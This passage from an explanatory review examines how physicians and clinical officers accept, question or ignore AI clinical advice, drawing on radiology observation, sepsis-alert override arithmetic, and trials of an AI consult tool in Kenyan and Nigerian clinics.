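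The same person can also respond differently from one encounter to the next. One COPD novice followed a different pattern for each patient. In the intensive-care study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who already had a plan took the AI's agreement as confirmation, while some who had not yet formed a plan adopted the AI's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that trainee radiologists' revisions of mammogram readings varied with the level of suspicion the AI assigned, the trainee's earlier confidence, and the individual trainee.

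The same person can act independently of the AI and defer to it within a single encounter. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees classified breast images and then chose the patient's next step. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they followed it on the next step in 19.4 percent of the cases they had classified correctly. These trainees would have seemed independent or deferential depending on whether a study recorded only the classification or only the next step.

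Patterns therefore describe single encounters better than they describe people. "Ignoring the AI" describes what a physician did with one piece of advice, and the case and the physician's confidence at the time affect how likely it is. Physicians probably have tendencies of their own. Some clinicians in the 2023 intensive-care study ignored the AI throughout, though each saw only three recommendations. To measure such tendencies, researchers would need many physicians to read the same cases, with enough conflicts between each physician and the AI, and a second session weeks later. They could then estimate how much of the variation in switching comes from the physician, the case or neither. Until someone does this, rather than sort its staff into types, the hospital would do better to teach every physician to recognise all the patterns and to warn them about the kinds of case on which its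 AI tends to fail.

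## Observing physicians who use AI at work

An experimenter can record all four items needed to classify a physician's errors: the initial judgment, the advice, the final decision and the truth (the correct diagnosis or the best treatment). Researchers who study physicians at work usually lack at least one of these, because physicians rarely write down what they think before they open the AI's answer, and many patients go home without anyone finding out whether the diagnosis was right.

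| Source | Initial judgment | Advice seen | Final decision | Truth | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Missing | Answer on record, but not whether the physician read it | Missing | Missing | Link questions to patients' records |
| Record of accepted and overridden alerts | Usually missing | Alert on record, but not whether the physician read it | The click is on record, but not always the treatment | Missing | Compare clicks with later orders, and have experts review a sample |
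| Observation with interviews | Available if the physician reasons aloud | Available | Available | Usually missing | Check later scans and biopsies |
| Trial in a working clinic | Available if the software saves early drafts | As for alerts | Available | Known for some patients | Follow patients up, or have a second clinician examine them |

### What clinicians ask

In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners had used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' medical questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, these clinicians submitted 270 million queries, and the number of monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The researchers used a language model to sort the queries by purpose and topic. Clinical decisions,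 particularly about treatment, accounted for 51.9 percent of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9 percent. Clinicians often asked about treatments outside their specialty.

Laboratory research, by contrast, has concentrated on diagnosis, often from images. Experiments with scans are relevant to radiologists, whose software gives unrequested advice, but they are a poor guide to how a physician responds to a chatbot's answer about a drug.

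The log records what clinicians ask but not what they do with the answer. A cardiologist who asks about an antibiotic may prescribe it, check a guideline first, or want reassurance about a choice already made. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, says that little is known about how many doctors use AI, what they use it for and how it affects patients. The study addresses only the first two. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, also notes a lack of real-world data on whether such tools improve patients' outcomes.

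Linking the log to patients' records would supply some of the missing items, but the comparison would still be unfair because clinicians choose when to consult the AI. Suppose a physician diagnoses 80 easy cases without AI and gets 90 percent of them right. The physician consults the AI on 20 hard cases and gets 13 right, three more than they would have alone. The records would show 90 percent accuracy without AI and 65 percent with it, so the AI would seem to do harm even though it helped. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which clinicians have access to the AI.

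### Why an override rate says nothing about quality

Hospitals often record whether a physician accepted or overrode an alert, but a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that physicians are ignoring good advice. Suppose a sepsis alert monitors 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. It goes off for 90 of those 100 and for 810 of the other 9,900. The alert catches most cases and wrongly flags only about 8 percent of patients without sepsis, but because sepsis is rare, 90 percent of its 900 alerts are false. Physicians who override 90 percent of these alerts could be dismissing only the false ones, or they could be dismissing some true ones as well.

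| How physicians respond | False alerts overridden | True alerts overridden | Override rate | Patients with sepsis whose alert was accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override only false alerts | 810 of 810 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 90 |
| Override at random | 729 of 810 | 81 of 90 | 90% | 9 |
| Override every true alert | 720 of 810 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0 |

Physicians who override only the false alerts have made no mistakes, and a hospital that pressed them to accept more alerts would cause unnecessary treatment. The override record also leaves out the ten patients with sepsis for whom no alert went off.

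Rejection rates for different systems are also hard to compare. In the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected 16 percent of the AI's positive findings on average. That could be the right rate for one system, but 90 percent could be right for a system that gives many more false alarms.

Alert fatigue makes override rates even harder to interpret. Clinicians who see many false or trivial alerts may start dismissing them unread, which raises their override rate. But the rate would also rise if they had learned to recognise false alerts. To tell these apart, a hospital would have to review a sample of alerts and calculate the override rate separately for true and false ones. If both rates have risen, physicians are probably paying less attention, but if only the rate for false alerts has risen, they have learned to recognise those alerts.

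A physician who has already ordered antibiotics may override an alert recommending them without disagreeing with it. Some researchers therefore look at what happens after an alert. Strong and colleagues describe a sepsis study that measured how often alerts led to action, whether clinicians started the treatment protocol, and sepsis deaths adjusted for patients' risk. Only four of the 26 treatment studies in the review defined success by patients' clinical outcomes.

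### Watching radiologists question the AI or ignore it

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is an observational study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. The researchers spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they were training students and residents, so the researchers got something like a think-aloud study without having to ask for one.

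All three departments used AI that gave a result without reasons. Radiologists formed their own view before looking at the AI's result, which differed from their view in most of the cases observed. Their next step depended on the department.

When the AI disagreed with them, chest radiologists looking for small lung nodules investigated. They zoomed in on the area the AI had marked, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". In one case, the AI marked three areas that a radiologist had not flagged. After checking, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. When the AI was unavailable one afternoon, another radiologist put a case aside and waited for it.

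Breast radiologists usually glanced at the area the AI had marked and dismissed it. One said, "I blow so many things off." They each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on a case. The third department estimated the maturity of children's bones from a hand X-ray. One radiologist there estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, then saw that the AI's estimate was close to 10. She looked at the same X-ray and reference book again and kept her answer.

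Radiologists in all three of these departments opened the AI's results, so a usage log could not have shown how the departments differed. A questionnaire probably would not have shown it either, since Lebovitz and colleagues found similar, mostly positive attitudes to AI in all three. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference: how much time radiologists had, whether the AI reduced their uncertainty, and what other evidence they could check. For example, a chest CT scan has many images that a radiologist can re-examine in different ways, while a hand X-ray is a single image. These explanations are plausible, but the study covered only three departments, which differed in all these respects at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

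Observation also cannot show who was right to ignore the AI. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of a suspicious area that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at new images and judged the area benign. The AI may have been right, but the researchers lacked the long-term follow-up needed to confirm it. Checking later biopsies and scans would have resolved some of these cases. An observer's presence may also make radiologists more careful, although that would be hard to keep up for ten months.

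Observation had an advantage over many other field studies because the AI stayed the same throughout. US rules at the time did not let an approved system keep learning, and its maker needed further approval for an updated version. When software does change during a study, physicians may accept more of its advice because they trust it more or because the advice has improved. Researchers therefore need to record which version produced each piece of advice.

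### Unresolved warnings in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, analysed nearly 40,000 ordinary visits to 15 clinics in Penda Health's network in Kenya. Penda had randomly given about half of the 106 clinicians access to AI Consult, which gives advice during visits using the language model GPT-4o. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, so the results may not carry over to physicians. Several of the researchers worked at Penda or at OpenAI, which makes the model and funded the study.

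An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60 percent of visits. The new version automatically checked the clinician's notes at several points in every visit and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concern, and yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Red showed a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before either changing the plan or carrying on.

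Penda's main measure of response was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. The tool also ran unseen for clinicians without access, so the researchers knew how often those clinicians' visits would have ended in red. This "shadow mode" gave them a comparison that override records usually lack.

At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended in red in both groups, so the warnings seemed to make little difference. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues to coach clinicians, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. The share in which the AI's first check was red also fell, from 45 to 35 percent, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians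 had learned to avoid common mistakes.

They credit much of the improvement to the coaching and feedback. This may be right, but the clinicians had also had a month's practice, and Penda had changed the AI's instructions and speed. Early on, for example, the AI gave too many red warnings about missing details of a patient's history, so Penda made it more lenient. A study that introduced these changes one at a time, or coached only some of the clinicians, could have separated their effects.

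The falling rate is also ambiguous because the AI judged only what clinicians wrote. A clinician could clear a warning by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. By the end, typical notes were about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. Clinicians were also right to leave some warnings red. One complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red by the end, which might reflect excellent care or too much deference to the AI.

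To check whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Treatment errors occurred in about 49 percent of visits with AI and about 57 percent without it. The raters found a treatment error in 68 percent of visits where the treatment warning stayed red, 54 percent where it ended yellow and 34 percent where it ended green. About a third of the red warnings left unresolved therefore concerned treatment that the raters considered acceptable. For diagnostic tests, the warning's colour had no clear relation to errors.

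The ratings are an imperfect measure of error. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error). This makes individual ratings unreliable, but it cannot easily explain a difference between the groups, because the raters didn't know which group each visit came from.

The researchers could not always tell whether a clinician had seen the AI's advice. In one case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the AI had issued several red warnings, including one to give oxygen. Early in the study, when this visit took place, red warnings did not always appear on the screen and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had rejected the advice or never seen it.

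### Whether the patients did better

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without almost the same tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. This time there were no extra incentives to follow the advice.

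An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 232 of these were outright refusals, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed the advice at least in part. Counting only refusals would have given a rate of 23 percent and missed most of the responses the panel considered unjustified.

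Clinicians may have had reasons that the notes didn't show. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that she finds its recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Correct advice can still add little. In one case, though, a warning about an infant's raised heart rate led Njeri to listen to the child's chest and discover signs of a heart defect.

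Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI more highly. But treatment failed (for example, the patient died or still had symptoms) for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. Adjustment made a large difference partly because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other.

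Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care. Few hospitals could run a trial that large for each new version of their software.

Easier measures of outcome can mislead. In the 2025 study, about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data. Among the rest, 7.9 percent of those who had received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who had received only appropriate medication. The patients given inappropriate medication may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they expected. If researchers had measured quality by return visits or visits to other clinics, they might have mistaken inappropriate prescribing for good care.

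### Recording all four items in a clinic

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, came closer to a complete record at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each of 21 community health workers with three years' training examined a patient, wrote a plan, received a language model's comments on it and then wrote a revised plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which one was written after the AI's advice. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia when a patient's symptoms and age or sex made them relevant.

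Across 660 visits, health workers changed their diagnosis in 41 percent of cases and their prescriptions in 54 percent. In 95 percent of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64 percent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The difference was less than one percentage point and could easily be chance. Fewer of the revised plans lacked a necessary medication, but health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians thought useless.

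The laboratory results were mixed too. After receiving the AI's advice, health workers ordered fewer unneeded malaria tests but more unneeded tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they did not find significantly more patients with any of the three conditions.

The saved drafts show why so many changes achieved so little. The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

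Abaluck and colleagues also tested how well reviewing written notes can substitute for seeing the patient. They selected 59 patients for whom the treating physician had seen serious harm or a large change in the plan, and gave the plans to doctors at a teaching hospital who had not met the patients. These doctors found errors 16 percentage points less often in the plans revised with AI. The physicians who had examined the patients found errors only 4 points less often in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance.

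This is a reason for caution about Penda's results, because its raters also saw only notes. AI advice may improve clinicians' notes more than the care they give. But the physicians on site were not necessarily right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The more highly trained hospital doctors may have better understood the long-term risk, or the physicians on site may have known better which patients would keep to a more demanding treatment.

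The study was also less like ordinary work than its setting suggests. Health workers knew that their plans would not be used to treat anyone, and they said they would normally have referred 77 percent of these patients to a physician. The study had no comparison group that revised its plans without advice.

### Field findings and laboratory findings

The Nigerian result resembles what Berger and colleagues found in ten laboratory datasets, where people were poor at telling right advice from wrong. The Nigerian health workers were less trained than the dermatologists and endoscopists in some of those datasets, and they judged treatment plans instead of images. Because the same weakness appeared in such different conditions, it is less likely to be a product of the laboratory.

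Observation in the US hospital also supports laboratory evidence that having physicians form their own view before seeing the AI's is a weak safeguard. All the radiologists did this, but only the chest radiologists regularly examined disagreements with the AI. Their behaviour matches active consideration in the COPD experiment, while the breast radiologists' behaviour often matches ignoring the AI. Experience seemed to influence which pattern physicians followed in the experiment, but the department mattered more in the hospital, perhaps because workload and the available images varied so much between departments, while an experiment holds them constant.

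Experiments with written cases and field studies differ most on how much AI helps. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 7 to 10 points higher on the cases when they used AI. The field studies found better notes but no clear benefit to patients. One reason is that a written case already contains the relevant facts, whereas in a clinic someone must first gather them by asking the right questions and examining the patient. In Nigeria, the AI's comments improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Another reason is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may not change their outcomes.

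Field and laboratory studies also expose clinicians to different mistakes. Experiments with planted errors often make half of the advice wrong, which helps researchers study over-reliance. In the Penda trial, the panel judged only 42 of 1,000 red warnings to be unsafe or inappropriate, so the main concern was that clinicians did not fully follow good advice. Those 42 cases are too few to show reliably how clinicians respond when a system that is usually right makes an error. At the same error rate, experts would have to review about 2,400 warnings to find 100 bad ones.
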